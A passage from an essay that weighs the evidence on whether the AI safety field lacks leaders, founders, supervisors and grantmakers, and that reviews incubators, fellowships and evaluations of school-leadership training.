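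The contrast between research and management is large enough to hold despite these problems. Employers who advertise for leaders mostly want people who can manage. Zurek infers that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach, whereas Asya Bergal advises recent hires at research laboratories to run field-building organisations. The tags are weak support for Zurek's inference because they record only the main skills, and an employer who asks for management may also expect the new director to understand the research, without saying so. Zurek warns against reading too much into the 8.6 per cent for the same reason.

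Even with perfect tags, we could not tell from a count of advertisements whether leaders are scarce. If two institutes each advertise for an executive director, one might receive a dozen good applications and fill the post in six weeks, while the other finds nobody and advertises again a year later. The count would be one for the first institute and two for the second, but a growing institute that needs two directors could also have a count of two. To measure a shortage, we would need to know how long each post stayed empty, how many candidates could have done the job, how many turned it down, and whether the employer had to raise the salary.

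A severe shortage might reduce the number of advertisements. Employers who expect nobody suitable to apply tend to approach people privately, and Zurek suspects the board misses many senior posts for this reason. The sample also extends well beyond donor-funded charities. Only 440 of the vacancies came from the 53 non-profits Zurek could identify, while 645 came from large AI and technology companies and 215 from Britain's AI Security Institute. The analysis is a decent guide to what employers want from a leader, but it contains almost no evidence of how easily they find one.

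### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from think tanks, companies, non-profits and government bodies. Most of them worked on technical safety. Their main complaint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others.

Once every senior researcher has as many juniors as they can supervise well, an organisation hires only people who can work alone from the start. A bad hire would use up scarce supervision, so the organisation relies on evidence from people it knows, especially someone who has worked with the candidate. As a result, many able juniors never get a first job, so they never become the senior people the field lacks.

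A shortage of supervisors could be slow to correct itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. A field has 100 supervisors with four juniors each. Juniors need three years to become independent, and a quarter of them then become supervisors. Each year about 133 of the 400 places become free, and 33 new supervisors add roughly another 133, so the field can take in about 270 people a year. If each supervisor could manage six juniors, it could take in 500. Some of the 2,000 or more research fellows of 2026 will go to AI companies or government, but the gap between fellows and places in this example is wide enough to explain many rejections even if the applicants are good.

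MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and does not state how many of the 23 people made each point. MATS trains the juniors whom employers struggle to absorb, and its funders include Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Still, the finding that employers lack people to supervise juniors is not especially convenient for MATS, because it weakens the case for training more of them.

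AI may be making the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than beginners, who tended to accept badly designed code. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on.

The interviews describe a shortage of research supervisors, which is different from a shortage of leaders in general. Someone who can choose a research question and correct four people's experiments may not know how to raise money or dismiss a finance director. A short leadership programme would not obviously help, because supervisors differ from juniors mainly in research experience. Some of the larger organisations did have supervisors with time to spare, but internal rules on staff numbers prevented them from hiring.

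### Grantmakers and the money they move

The most persuasive evidence of a shortage concerns grantmakers. Jake Mendel joined Coefficient's technical AI safety team in late 2024. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), he reported that the team had tripled in size within a year while its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Even then, only three people were investigating grants. The team thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before.

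If that last judgement is right, there must have been good work that the team had lacked the time to find or assess. Had it already been funding everything worthwhile, extra grantmakers would have had to fund weaker proposals, and the average grant would have become worse. For example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him and Rajashree Agrawal to think bigger and gave them $1 million. They went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should, and they told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

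Mendel was recruiting for his own team when he wrote this, and the team was assessing its own work. Most of the grants were also too recent to have produced results, so "about the same" was a forecast. The tripling of both the team and its budget does not prove that hiring led to the higher spending, because a donor who decides to spend more on AI safety will hire more people to spend it.

Coefficient's hiring record adds some support. When it offered Mendel the job, he was the only candidate it was still considering, and it had no backup. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists and described itself as acutely short of capacity. It moved the deadline from 17 to 24 May because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser wrote that its hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer recruits than planned.

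Part of this shortage comes from Coefficient's own hiring standards. Mendel explained that the team wants people who could succeed in research, most of whom do not want to leave research. He expected to lower the bar slightly but thought lowering it a lot would do damage over time, and he conceded the team might have the balance wrong. A reader who had talked to Coefficient about its choices sent it a list of about ten people with the deep technical understanding that the reader thought most of its grantmakers lacked. Many of the people on the list did not want to give up their other work entirely but were interested in distributing money part-time. If that is typical, the field has more people able to judge grants than people willing to do it full-time.

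In March 2026, Julian Hazell roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme heads and advisers. The summer 2026 version of Manifund's bulletin lists the equivalent of 109 full-time staff at 11 funders, 70 of them at Coefficient. Its forecasts of 2026 giving work out to about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient, $27 million at Longview and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation, which has two people on the work. Manifund's lower November forecast for Longview reduces its figure to $15 million.

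Foundations have a staff shortage if good proposals go unfunded because nobody has time to read them. Hazell says this often happens, and the Anthropic pledges could bring many more proposals and dollars. Having few staff for a lot of money isn't enough to show a shortage, since a foundation with one employee could give $1 billion to a single large institute.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It had hired people, but it had also simplified its procedure. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient removed several steps that caused delay. It approved a first $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. It also made much larger grants,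 including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. So a slow procedure had caused some of what looked like a lack of grantmakers, and the existing staff could grant far more money once the procedure changed. Coefficient still names staff time as the main limit on its growth.

A grantmaker can approve a budget of tens of millions of dollars in a fortnight, but the director then has to find managers for all the new staff. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years and plans to use it to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos doubled its staff in six months, intended to double it again in the next six, and advertised ten posts.

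All this is little evidence about the supply of chief executives, though some of it suggests that there were more capable ones than people thought. Coefficient's technical team could not have found good uses for another $100 million within a year unless competent people were available to run the projects. Gross and Agrawal needed someone to take them seriously and give them the money, but they did not need to learn how to be founders before they started.

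However, Muehlhauser says that dozens of projects still need founders, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors, and better technology for checking that countries keep to agreements on AI. Coefficient had not received good applications for many of these, so it began looking for founders itself, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a programme to find and fund them. This is probably the best evidence for a shortage of founders, because it comes from a funder with money and specific projects in mind. But Muehlhauser does not report how many possible founders Coefficient approached or why they refused. Some of the best candidates work at AI companies, and they may be able to lead but unwilling to give up shares worth millions.

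### Three searches for a chief executive

A few organisations have publicly changed leaders in 2026. The most awkward case is Constellation, the field-building organisation that argues most strongly for a shortage of generalists. *Director of Business Operations*, a job advertisement it had online in about April, listed Meghna Mann as president, with some 30 staff and an annual budget of about $20 million. By early December, it listed Nicole Ross as interim chief executive. Her move left the events and coordination team she had led with an interim director as well.

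The outcome of Constellation's search is still open. The organisation has been without a permanent chief executive for at most eight months, which is not extraordinarily long. The delay could be due to a lack of candidates, but a cautious board or a late start could explain it equally well.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, sought its first chief executive in an advertisement dated 27 April (*Chief Executive Officer*, 2026). *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would start in October. She had spent two years working on strategy with the executives of Britain's AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. The foundation found someone with both experience and context in about five months, but the Institute lost her, so the field as a whole gained no one.

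The Center for AI Safety recruited its new president, Devin Kim, from the AI company xAI in June, according to *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The center already had an executive director, Dan Hendrycks, so this hire is less of a test of the leadership shortage than a search for someone to take sole charge would be.

Three cases are too few to show how common long searches are, and they are not a fair sample, because organisations announce appointments but rarely announce failed searches. It would take a few weeks to list every AI safety non-profit that has changed its leader since 2023, with the dates when the old leader left and the new one started. That list would be more useful than any of the surveys.

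### Hobbhahn's unused candidates

People who doubt that AI safety lacks talent often point to the number of good applicants it rejects. Hobbhahn, who called for more organisations on these grounds in 2023, guessed that there were about twice as many people who could contribute usefully within a month of starting as there were places for them. Including those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring, he put the ratio at about 20 to 1. He used no formal method and relied on his impressions from Apollo's hiring and from seeing whom other organisations turned away.

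He thought the field need not worry much if over half of the new organisations failed. Little would be lost, because most of their staff could not otherwise have contributed, and people from failed organisations could take what they had learned elsewhere. He thought it reasonable to fund up to five fairly junior researchers for a year if they had a sensible plan.

Hobbhahn's higher estimate is weakest on supervision, because most of the people it includes would need mentors, and Teichman's interviewees thought mentors were what was missing. Hobbhahn had anticipated this objection. He wrote that every senior person was once junior, that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that other potential mentors worked in large laboratories that were growing too slowly to give them many newcomers to teach. On this view, supervisors are scarce partly because people have too few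 places to practise supervising. He may well be right about some of these people, but he offers no evidence about how many, and a field in which inexperienced people supervise one another will also make more mistakes.

He also reported that before starting Apollo he had worried that operations staff would be hard to find, but stopped worrying once he saw how many good ones wanted to enter AI safety. He suspected that earlier employers had struggled because they described operations as the work nobody else wanted. Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, found in 2026 that a non-research vacancy often attracted at most five qualified people. Circumstances may have changed, and a new laboratory hiring its first operations manager needs a different kind of person from a 30-person organisation hiring a head of department. Differences in how employers describe and judge the job could matter just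 as much.

A reply to Hobbhahn from Ajeya Cotra, then in charge of technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, suggests why so few new organisations appeared. She was the only person there who worked mainly on such grants. She had started in November 2022 and spent her first months helping academics who had lost money when FTX collapsed. She avoided open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. New organisations also faced a higher bar than individual researchers, because organisations with young and inexperienced founders had often run into complications.

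In 2023, a donor had money, researchers wanted jobs, and at least a few people were willing to found organisations, but the money had to go through one overworked grantmaker. To a rejected researcher this looked like a lack of jobs, and to a would-be founder it looked like a lack of money. A surplus of junior people can therefore exist alongside a serious shortage of people in one or two senior roles, and the shortage may even cause the surplus. The 2023 case is weaker evidence of a shortage of founders, although Hobbhahn thought that few researchers also had the skills to build an organisation.

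### Poor hiring

Organisations may also be bad at recognising the people they need. Zurek points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers at popular fellowships have very little time for each application. Many fellowships that accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants still leave some places empty. Either thousands of applicants could not benefit from these programmes, or the selectors are turning away a fair number who could.

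One reader who replied to Hobbhahn on the forum had led a data science team, managed a large computing budget and studied AI safety full-time for about 18 months, but many organisations had turned him down. He later added that his comment had led to a good job, so a lack of ability was probably not the obstacle. This is only one case, and people whose comments led nowhere had little reason to report it.

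The volume of applications seems to be making selection harder. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* described employers sorting through a growing number of applications, some of them prepared with AI. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review, several leaders in the field want expert recruiters to help their organisations grow. An experienced recruiter might help an organisation with 600 applicants more than a new programme that adds another 20.

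Better hiring would not remove the shortage of supervisors, because even perfectly chosen juniors need supervision. It could do more to fill head of operations and chief of staff roles, where employers have to weigh experience against commitment to the cause and may be rejecting people who would learn what they lack. Coefficient now encourages the organisations it supports to compete for the best people by offering higher salaries. If that fills the vacancies, the earlier shortage was at least partly due to a lack of money.

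### Organisations that still lack money

Several well-known organisations could apparently spend more than they receive. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an occasional grant assessor for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thought that five of them could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He did not understand why Coefficient needed more grantmakers when it could simply give these groups more money. The Fund's temporary assessors spend a month or two on a round and distribute millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements.

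Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want more donors besides Coefficient, or its next project may be worthwhile but less so than others Coefficient could fund. It may also have only recently found a use for more money, or be waiting for a grantmaker to have time for it. Only the last two reasons result from a lack of staff at Coefficient. He also said his team spends much of its time identifying gaps and finding founders, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

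Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient would not remove two of the obstacles to funding campaigners. People who lobby for AI regulation, or who want a pause in the development of the most powerful systems, complain that they have very little money while research charities have plenty. They would probably say this anyway because they are asking for donations, but legal limits on their funding make the complaint more credible. Most of Coefficient's money comes through Good Ventures, a private foundation, and American law forbids private foundations from paying for election campaigns and tightly restricts their support for lobbying. Coefficient also avoids some kinds of work to protect its own position.

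A campaign group in that position may have an able director, volunteers who would like to be paid, and no funder willing or legally able to support its main work. Sending the director on a leadership course would do little to help the group, unless the director met a donor there who was willing and able to fund that work.

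## What short leadership programmes have achieved

It is hard to tell from the results of short leadership programmes whether people can learn to lead quickly, because most programmes select and fund people as well as teach them. A course that teaches nothing can still be worth attending if it introduces a campaigner to the right donor. Suppose an incubator accepts ten of 100 applicants and gives each of them $100,000 and a month of classes. A year later, six are running organisations. If four would have done so without any help, and a fifth needed only the money, the classes produced one leader.

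### Catalyze and BlueDot

Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in the winter of 2024–25 for people who wanted to start technical AI safety organisations. It sought committed, open-minded applicants who wanted to prevent severe harm from AI and had technical skills, operational skills or both. They also needed a rough plan for an organisation or had to be willing to join someone else's. In the first phase, held online in November and December, participants worked on joint projects to find out whether they would make good co-founders. Catalyze then chose which teams would continue in London in January, where they planned their organisations with help from mentors. They could also request a stipend and meet donors and investors. Much of the pilot was therefore spent matching co-founders, and the mentors did most of the teaching.

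Eleven organisations took part, according to Catalyze Impact. They included TamperSec, which makes protective boxes for AI hardware, and More Light, which supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. At least seven of the 11 listed only one founder, which is disappointing because the programme spent its first phase on finding co-founders. Some of the organisations would probably have existed anyway. TamperSec, for example, had been operating full-time since September 2024 and credited three backers besides Catalyze.

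Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 11 still operate. By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organisations, and most had raised six- or seven-figure sums, according to the copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. Raising money shows that a founder can persuade a donor, which is part of the job, but it does not show that the organisation lasted or did anything useful. For example, Coordinal, a company that two of the pilot's founders started, raised $125,000 but has since wound down.

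BlueDot's first Incubator Week began as a five-day version of its introductory course on the risks of advanced AI, for which BlueDot invited seven people to London. On the first day, BlueDot decided to run something more like an incubator, aiming to find at least one pair of co-founders, but realised almost at once that no two of the seven would start something together. The participants wrote six documents, each matching a problem with a possible solution. One participant went from a first thought on Tuesday to what BlueDot considered a compelling pitch on Friday.

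BlueDot then gave £50,000 to one start-up from the group, Exona, which works out how to price the risks of AI models. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and begun hiring. One funded start-up from seven people is a good result for a five-day programme, if the programme contributed much to it. BlueDot does not say how developed Exona's plans were beforehand.

For the second round, BlueDot wanted people who had already done well on its courses, which had received more than 2,000 applications. Participants were to spend Monday working out step by step how a threat might develop, and the next two days designing a response and phoning experts about it. They would write a pitch on Thursday and ask BlueDot for money on Friday. The programme has since moved to San Francisco, where BlueDot pays all expenses, offers grants of up to $200,000 and asks applicants to bring a friend or colleague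 they might start something with.

BlueDot reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That averages more than $200,000 each, but a large investment in one company could account for most of the total. The week-long programme gives people practice in defining a problem and asking for money, and lets pairs see whether they enjoy working together before either person quits a job. Participants have no staff, so it can't give them much practice in managing people.

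### What went wrong at Coordinal

Ronak Mehta had recently finished a MATS fellowship and left his job as a machine-learning engineer when he joined the Catalyze pilot. He wanted to build a platform for safety research where a researcher would describe an experiment and AI agents would write the code, run it and produce a report. He found a co-founder during the programme, but the partnership did not work out, so in early 2025 he teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, another participant with a similar plan.

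They spent much of the next six months on demonstrations and grant applications, but received no grants. Their $125,000 came from an investor who had turned both of them down when they pitched at Catalyze. Mehta changed the investor's mind with an email that took him about three hours to write. In September the pair joined a second programme, the 50/50 accelerator. They split up in October, and Mehta and his next co-founder split up in January 2026. Three of Mehta's partnerships had then ended in a year, including the one he began at Catalyze.

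He made a last attempt alone. He nearly tripled his system's average score on a test of AI research ability, at a cost of about $30,000, but newer models soon matched the result. A friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. In April Coefficient declined his proposed one-year budget of $1 million, saying he had too little research experience. In May he published an account of what had gone wrong.

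Mehta blames several things. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors, and the rest would have paid two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for six months at most. He was trying to build an organisation, do research and run complicated computer systems at once. AI companies kept releasing tools that did what his did. He also ignored his doubts about co-founders and showed his work to hardly anyone, which he calls a "standard mistake".

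He probably did not lack advice, since he had access to mentors and experienced entrepreneurs while he was making some of these mistakes. Founders can easily agree that they should show people an early version, then decide that their own is not ready. The programmes gave him possible colleagues and access to an investor, but they could not give him the research record that Coefficient wanted.

Mehta says he learned a great deal in about 18 months, including how to set up a company, run a payroll, write agreements with co-founders and end them on good terms. His account supports Kidd's view that people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it, but also suggests that this is slow and expensive. We can't infer much from it about how often incubated organisations fail, since most founders whose projects close don't write about it so candidly.

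### The residencies of 2026

The Generator Residency comes closest to what advocates of training leaders have asked for. Kairos and Constellation brought 27 generalists to Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with housing, travel and a stipend of $6,000 a month. The stipends alone must have cost about $400,000. The residency was designed to be closer to a supervised first job than to a course. Residents would spend the first few weeks writing proposals and getting to know people, then carry out a project with a budget and a mentor. There were also seminars.

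Some residents took on substantial work, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting an organisation, and spent most of his time on recruitment. Eliana Du did the same job for Nicole Ross, now Constellation's interim chief executive, and helped with its search for a permanent one. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned eight days in Washington for 15 technical people interested in policy.

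At least ten of the 27 were working on ways to bring other people into AI safety or match them with jobs. Such projects are good practice for future field-builders, but they make the residency's effects harder to assess. A workshop may look successful because its participants go on to another fellowship, which then counts the same people among its own successes.

Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want full-time jobs will have one at a useful organisation within 12 months, by August 2027. They have not yet announced placement figures. Kairos was expanding quickly after the summer and might sensibly hire its own graduates, but job offers from other employers would be more independent evidence that the residents had learned something. It would also matter whether the residents were leading anything or had become junior programme staff.

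BlueDot's *Programs* describes the Deep Field Fellowship as offering "years of AI safety context in eight weeks" to people who have decided to work in the field but are new to it or know only one part of it. BlueDot pays for their flights, housing and food in San Francisco, and the next round starts in February 2027. The description gives no results. Even if the fellowship provides that context, a leader needs other things too, so it may most help people who already know how to run something.

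Two programmes for founders are too new to have results. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* track ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December 2026, though some fellows can continue for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows build something new with regular guidance from a founder, programme director or investor. One mentor asked applicants for a record of running something in AI safety or impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a leading consultancy with quick promotions. Fellows with that experience may do very well, but their success would not be evidence that ten weeks can turn a beginner into a leader.

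Constellation will host three to six founding teams for six months from January 2027. Applicants need a plan that they have already tested with people who know the subject, and Constellation expects most of them to have money already. It offers desks, introductions, help with hiring and a staff member to consult, but no funding. It also offers no curriculum, because it believes that founders at this stage mainly need the right people nearby and honest feedback rather than classes.

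| Programme | Length | Main function | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze pilot | About three months | Matches founders and introduces them to funders | 11 organisations took part; number surviving unknown |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Five days | Selects and funds, with some practice in planning | 50 participants, more than $10 million raised |
| Generator Residency | Eleven weeks | Trains through supervised projects | 27 residents; job target runs to August 2027 |
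| Deep Field Fellowship | Eight weeks | Teaches context | None reported |
| MATS founding track | Ten weeks, with extensions | Selects and mentors | First round has just ended |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Six months | Selects and hosts | Starts in January 2027 |

### Leaders who came out of a research fellowship

MATS produced founders before it had a programme for them. It reports that 10 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active, including Apollo, Timaeus and Theorem. This is a share of alumni, so three alumni who co-founded the same organisation are counted separately. It is still impressive for a fellowship of about 12 weeks spent mostly on mentored research.

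As with Y Combinator, some of those founders would probably have succeeded without the programme. Suppose MATS accepts 50 people and narrowly rejects another 50, and five of those accepted and three of those rejected later start organisations. If the two groups were otherwise similar, MATS was responsible for about two of its five founders. It could report that 10 per cent of its participants started organisations, but the programme raised that share by only about 4 percentage points.

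MATS could make this comparison, since it knows which applicants it nearly accepted. The research would not be very hard. Kairos recently found about 80 former participants working in AI safety by having an AI agent search for them and then checking the results by hand, and the same method would work for rejected applicants. The comparison would be imperfect because some of those applicants will have attended another fellowship, but it would be much better than counting only the people who got in.

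For now, the best evidence is what the founders themselves think. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them replied, or 46 per cent. Hobbhahn was not alone in crediting MATS with his organisation, but the answers from other founders vary in a believable way:

- Cadenza Labs probably would not have happened in any form.
- PRISM Eval possibly would not have happened. MATS brought it forward by more than six months and made it much better.
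- Something like Timaeus's research programme would probably have come about anyway, but MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

People who got their first break through a programme may give it too much credit, and those who gained least had less reason to reply. However, the founder of Timaeus could easily have given MATS all the credit and did not. Some of these organisations probably would not exist without MATS, and others probably started sooner because of it.

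A donor who adds up the successes that different programmes report may count the same organisation twice. For example, Theorem's founders gave much of the credit to Coefficient's grant, and MATS also lists Theorem among its alumni companies. Both may deserve credit, because a founder can need both a fellowship and a grant.

MATS mostly helped its alumni with their research careers. In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents across all cohorts, though MATS warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to take part. Respondents mentioned research or technical skill most often, 32 times, compared with 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. MATS concludes that connections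 and credentials mattered more than skill, which is true if the last three are combined. The main answers did not include learning to manage people.

Hobbhahn had to learn to run a laboratory on the job, which suggests that a founder may not need a programme to learn leadership.

### How two other leaders learned

Rachel Weinberg's career looks more like an apprenticeship. She founded the Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. Before that, she started an effective altruism group at university, helped run retreats, worked on a futurism conference that lost its venue at the last minute, and ran another conference in 2024. She told Bergal that she benefited from being on a small, messy team, where it was easy to stand out by taking on more responsibility and following through. She also said Austin Chen gave her just enough confidence to risk starting the Curve.

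Kidd told Bergal that his most important influence was the effective altruism group he had helped to run at the University of Queensland, partly because it had given him experience of managing projects and building a field. He already had some of that experience when he went to Icecone, the short workshop he had credited with his connections. He ranked Icecone third, after a book about threats to humanity. The research phase of MATS came last of seven, although he said the chance to think and read had been crucial to expanding the programme later.

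In both accounts, short programmes look useful when someone has already had some practice and needs encouragement or an introduction. Presumably other people also ran a university group and attended a good workshop but then did little in AI safety, and Bergal had no reason to ask them.

Her 2023 survey has the same gap, even though it was much larger. Its respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, and 60 per cent of them named something her team had funded when describing how they got there. The survey did not cover people who took part in the same programmes and then went into other fields, such as banking. Suppose a university group has 100 members and ten of them enter AI safety. If six of those ten name the group as an influence, the result is 60 per cent, but that figure leaves out the 90 members who went elsewhere. It also doesn't show how many of the six would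 have entered the field anyway, through a book or a friend.

In the detailed answers, people named longer involvement more often than short courses. A university group appeared in 82 people's top four, while seven named Redwood's machine learning bootcamps, six named MATS and five named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course. The gap is partly because MATS was new and small in the years the answers mostly describe, and because far more people had access to a university group. Still, the survey offers little evidence that a few intense weeks usually do more than several years among interested friends.

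It doesn't measure leadership either. Bergal thinks in-person events often lead people to take a career change seriously for the first time, which seems plausible. Kairos goes further and calls short workshops the best method it knows for getting people who have heard of AI safety to move into it full-time. But while people can decide to enter a field over a weekend, they may be no better at running an organisation afterwards.

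### Charities built around a chosen idea

Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator mostly for global health and animal charities, has its own researchers look for promising ideas and then recruits founders to carry them out. For its February 2026 programme, it recommended six new charities after months of research. The founders receive mentors, funding and a set process for turning the idea into an organisation. Because they don't have to work out what the world most needs, which is one of the hardest parts of founding, the incubator can choose them mainly for their ability to get things done.

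Charity Entrepreneurship reports that it has distributed $3.6 million in seed grants and that its charities have reached more than 75 million people. It says many of them may be as much as 20 to 60 times as cost-effective as the charities rated most highly by GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. These figures come from the incubator and promote its programme. Even if they are right, we cannot tell from them whether the charities succeeded mainly because their founders learned a lot, because the founders were exceptional to begin with, or because the researchers had picked an excellent idea.

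AI safety could copy the division of labour more easily than it could match the results. Coefficient already has a list of organisations it wants someone to start, and a founder with less strategic judgement could begin with one of those. But a health charity can count the people it treats and change course if a method fails. Someone who takes the idea of an independent auditor of AI companies from Coefficient's list will have to keep deciding which dangers to look for, how to respond when a company refuses access, and what to do when the technology changes.

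### Principals and superintendents

The strongest studies of leadership training in this comparison come from American schools, where researchers can follow many leaders and compare their pupils' test scores. New Leaders, a non-profit founded in 2000, trains principals for urban schools. Education Week (2014) describes a demanding admissions process and a one-year residency with an experienced principal. Graduates then receive at least another year of support and coaching.

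New Leaders hired RAND in 2006 to evaluate the programme, and the evaluation lasted seven years. RAND found that pupils at schools with New Leaders principals made slightly more progress than similar pupils elsewhere. Education Week reports that up to the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, the typical difference was 0.7 percentile points in reading and 1.3 in maths. In maths, a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 would move up about one place. Effects also varied by district, according to RAND's *Innovative School Principal Development Program Demonstrates Positive Student Achievement Gains* (2014).

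New Leaders changed the programme from 2012, introducing standard assignments for all trainees and working more closely with the officials who supervise principals. *Preparing School Leaders for Success*, by Gates, Baird and colleagues, evaluated it again for 2012 to 2017. According to Giving Compass's summary, pupils up to the eighth grade scored at least 3 per cent higher in maths and about 2 per cent higher in English where a New Leaders principal had been in charge for at least three years. K-12 Dive reports that the gains were larger than in the first study. These results may slightly overstate the programme's effect if the weakest principals left before their third year.

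Both evaluations tested the whole package, so they can't separate the effect of the training from that of the strict selection. A similar programme in New York City, which spent 14 months preparing principals for low-performing schools, did less well. *Training Your Own*, a study of schools where the programme's graduates had served for three years or more, found that these graduates performed about as well as other new principals. That result is disappointing if the programme was meant to produce better principals than other routes did, though doing as well in difficult schools may have been an achievement.

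These studies give some support for careful preparation but are discouraging about training leaders quickly. The more successful programme placed people in a school for a year under a working principal and kept helping them afterwards, yet its measured effect was small. A week-long AI safety incubator could still have a larger effect on its best participants, because it might lead to a new organisation, whereas a school will have a principal anyway. That would be an effect on whether people become leaders, while the school studies are about how well they lead.

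The Broad Academy trained people to run whole school districts, many of them from business or the military. Almost a third of the 100 largest American districts had hired a graduate by 2015, according to *The Role of Philanthropy in Public Education*. When the Broad Foundation, which backed the academy, committed another $20 million to training district leaders, it announced that 80 per cent of graduates who had served as superintendents for four years had raised achievement faster than other districts in their states.

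That figure leaves out everyone who did not last four years, and graduates stayed for only 3.5 years on average. A superintendent whose district is doing badly seems more likely to leave early, so those who stayed would look good even if the training had done nothing. *Public-Sector Leadership and Venture Philanthropy* (Dee, Loeb and Shi, 2020) avoided this problem by following large districts over 20 years. It found no clear effect on enrolment, school closures, spending per pupil or the proportion of students who completed school. Broad superintendents' stays were also 18 per cent shorter than those of other superintendents in the same districts.

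Even excellent training might have been hard to detect, because superintendents have little effect on pupils' test scores. A Brookings Institution study of North Carolina, described in Education Week's *District Leadership* (2014), found that they accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variance in children's maths scores. A share of variance makes the effect look smaller than it is. The square root of 0.003 is about 0.055, so a superintendent one standard deviation better than average would raise scores by about 0.055 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil in the middle would rise about two percentile points. A training programme would have to improve superintendents a great deal to achieve that.

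The director of a 12-person charity has far more influence over what staff do than a school superintendent has, so the weak results for superintendents do not show that training AI safety leaders would be useless. One finding about the Broad Academy may carry over better. Districts that hired its graduates began to move towards more charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The academy may have taught this approach or selected people who already favoured it. Either way, leaders who came through one donor's programme pushed their organisations in a common direction. In AI safety, Coefficient funds many of the programmes and employers, so leaders trained this way could spread a good strategy or a mistaken one very quickly.

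### Which skills a short programme can supply

Context is probably the part of leadership that people can learn fastest. Employers in the interview studies thought an experienced professional could learn enough for many posts within weeks, and MATS alumni describe picking up experienced researchers' view of the field by spending time with them. Nobody has tested how long people take to learn this context or how well they retain it. A person can also learn the main arguments long before they can judge whether a research plan is good or merely fashionable.

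A short programme can also help someone find a co-founder, an investor or the confidence to resign. Founders' accounts support this better than the programmes' totals do. Weinberg and Hobbhahn both describe being encouraged to do something they were already considering, though Kidd may be right that a founder's temperament is rare. This kind of help probably works best for people who already have a project and are close to starting it. BlueDot had little success pairing seven strangers, and now asks people to bring their own co-founders.

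No comparable evidence shows that AI safety programmes have taught anyone to manage staff. The programmes report jobs, organisations and money raised, so a director who raised $2 million and then drove away half the team would look like a success for at least a year. The school studies do suggest that people can learn to run an institution better through a year or more of practice with an experienced person beside them. Strategic judgement is even harder to assess, as the dispute between Habryka and Kidd showed.

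People who are already managers would be easier to study. Joe Hajj, a Generator resident, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and found that new managers typically receive no training and learn by trial and error or from whatever help they can find. He wrote a curriculum based on the interviews and began piloting workshops with his adviser, Max Dalton.

Those workshops could provide a fair test of quick training. If 40 managers signed up, Hajj could choose 20 by lot to attend first and ask the others to wait six months. Staff in both groups could rate their managers before the first workshop and again just before the second group began. Because chance decided who went first, any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the teaching. A trial of this size would miss a small improvement, but one that small would hardly justify making someone an executive director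 after a few weeks of classes.

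## How time and cost change the choice

Six months of preparation is a small delay for someone who will lead an organisation for 20 years, but a large one if human leaders will matter for only two more years. Many people in AI safety take the shorter timeline seriously because they expect AI to do most skilled work soon.

### How much time is left

Forecasts of AI progress made in 2026 differ by several years. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates still, and somewhat more confidence in them.

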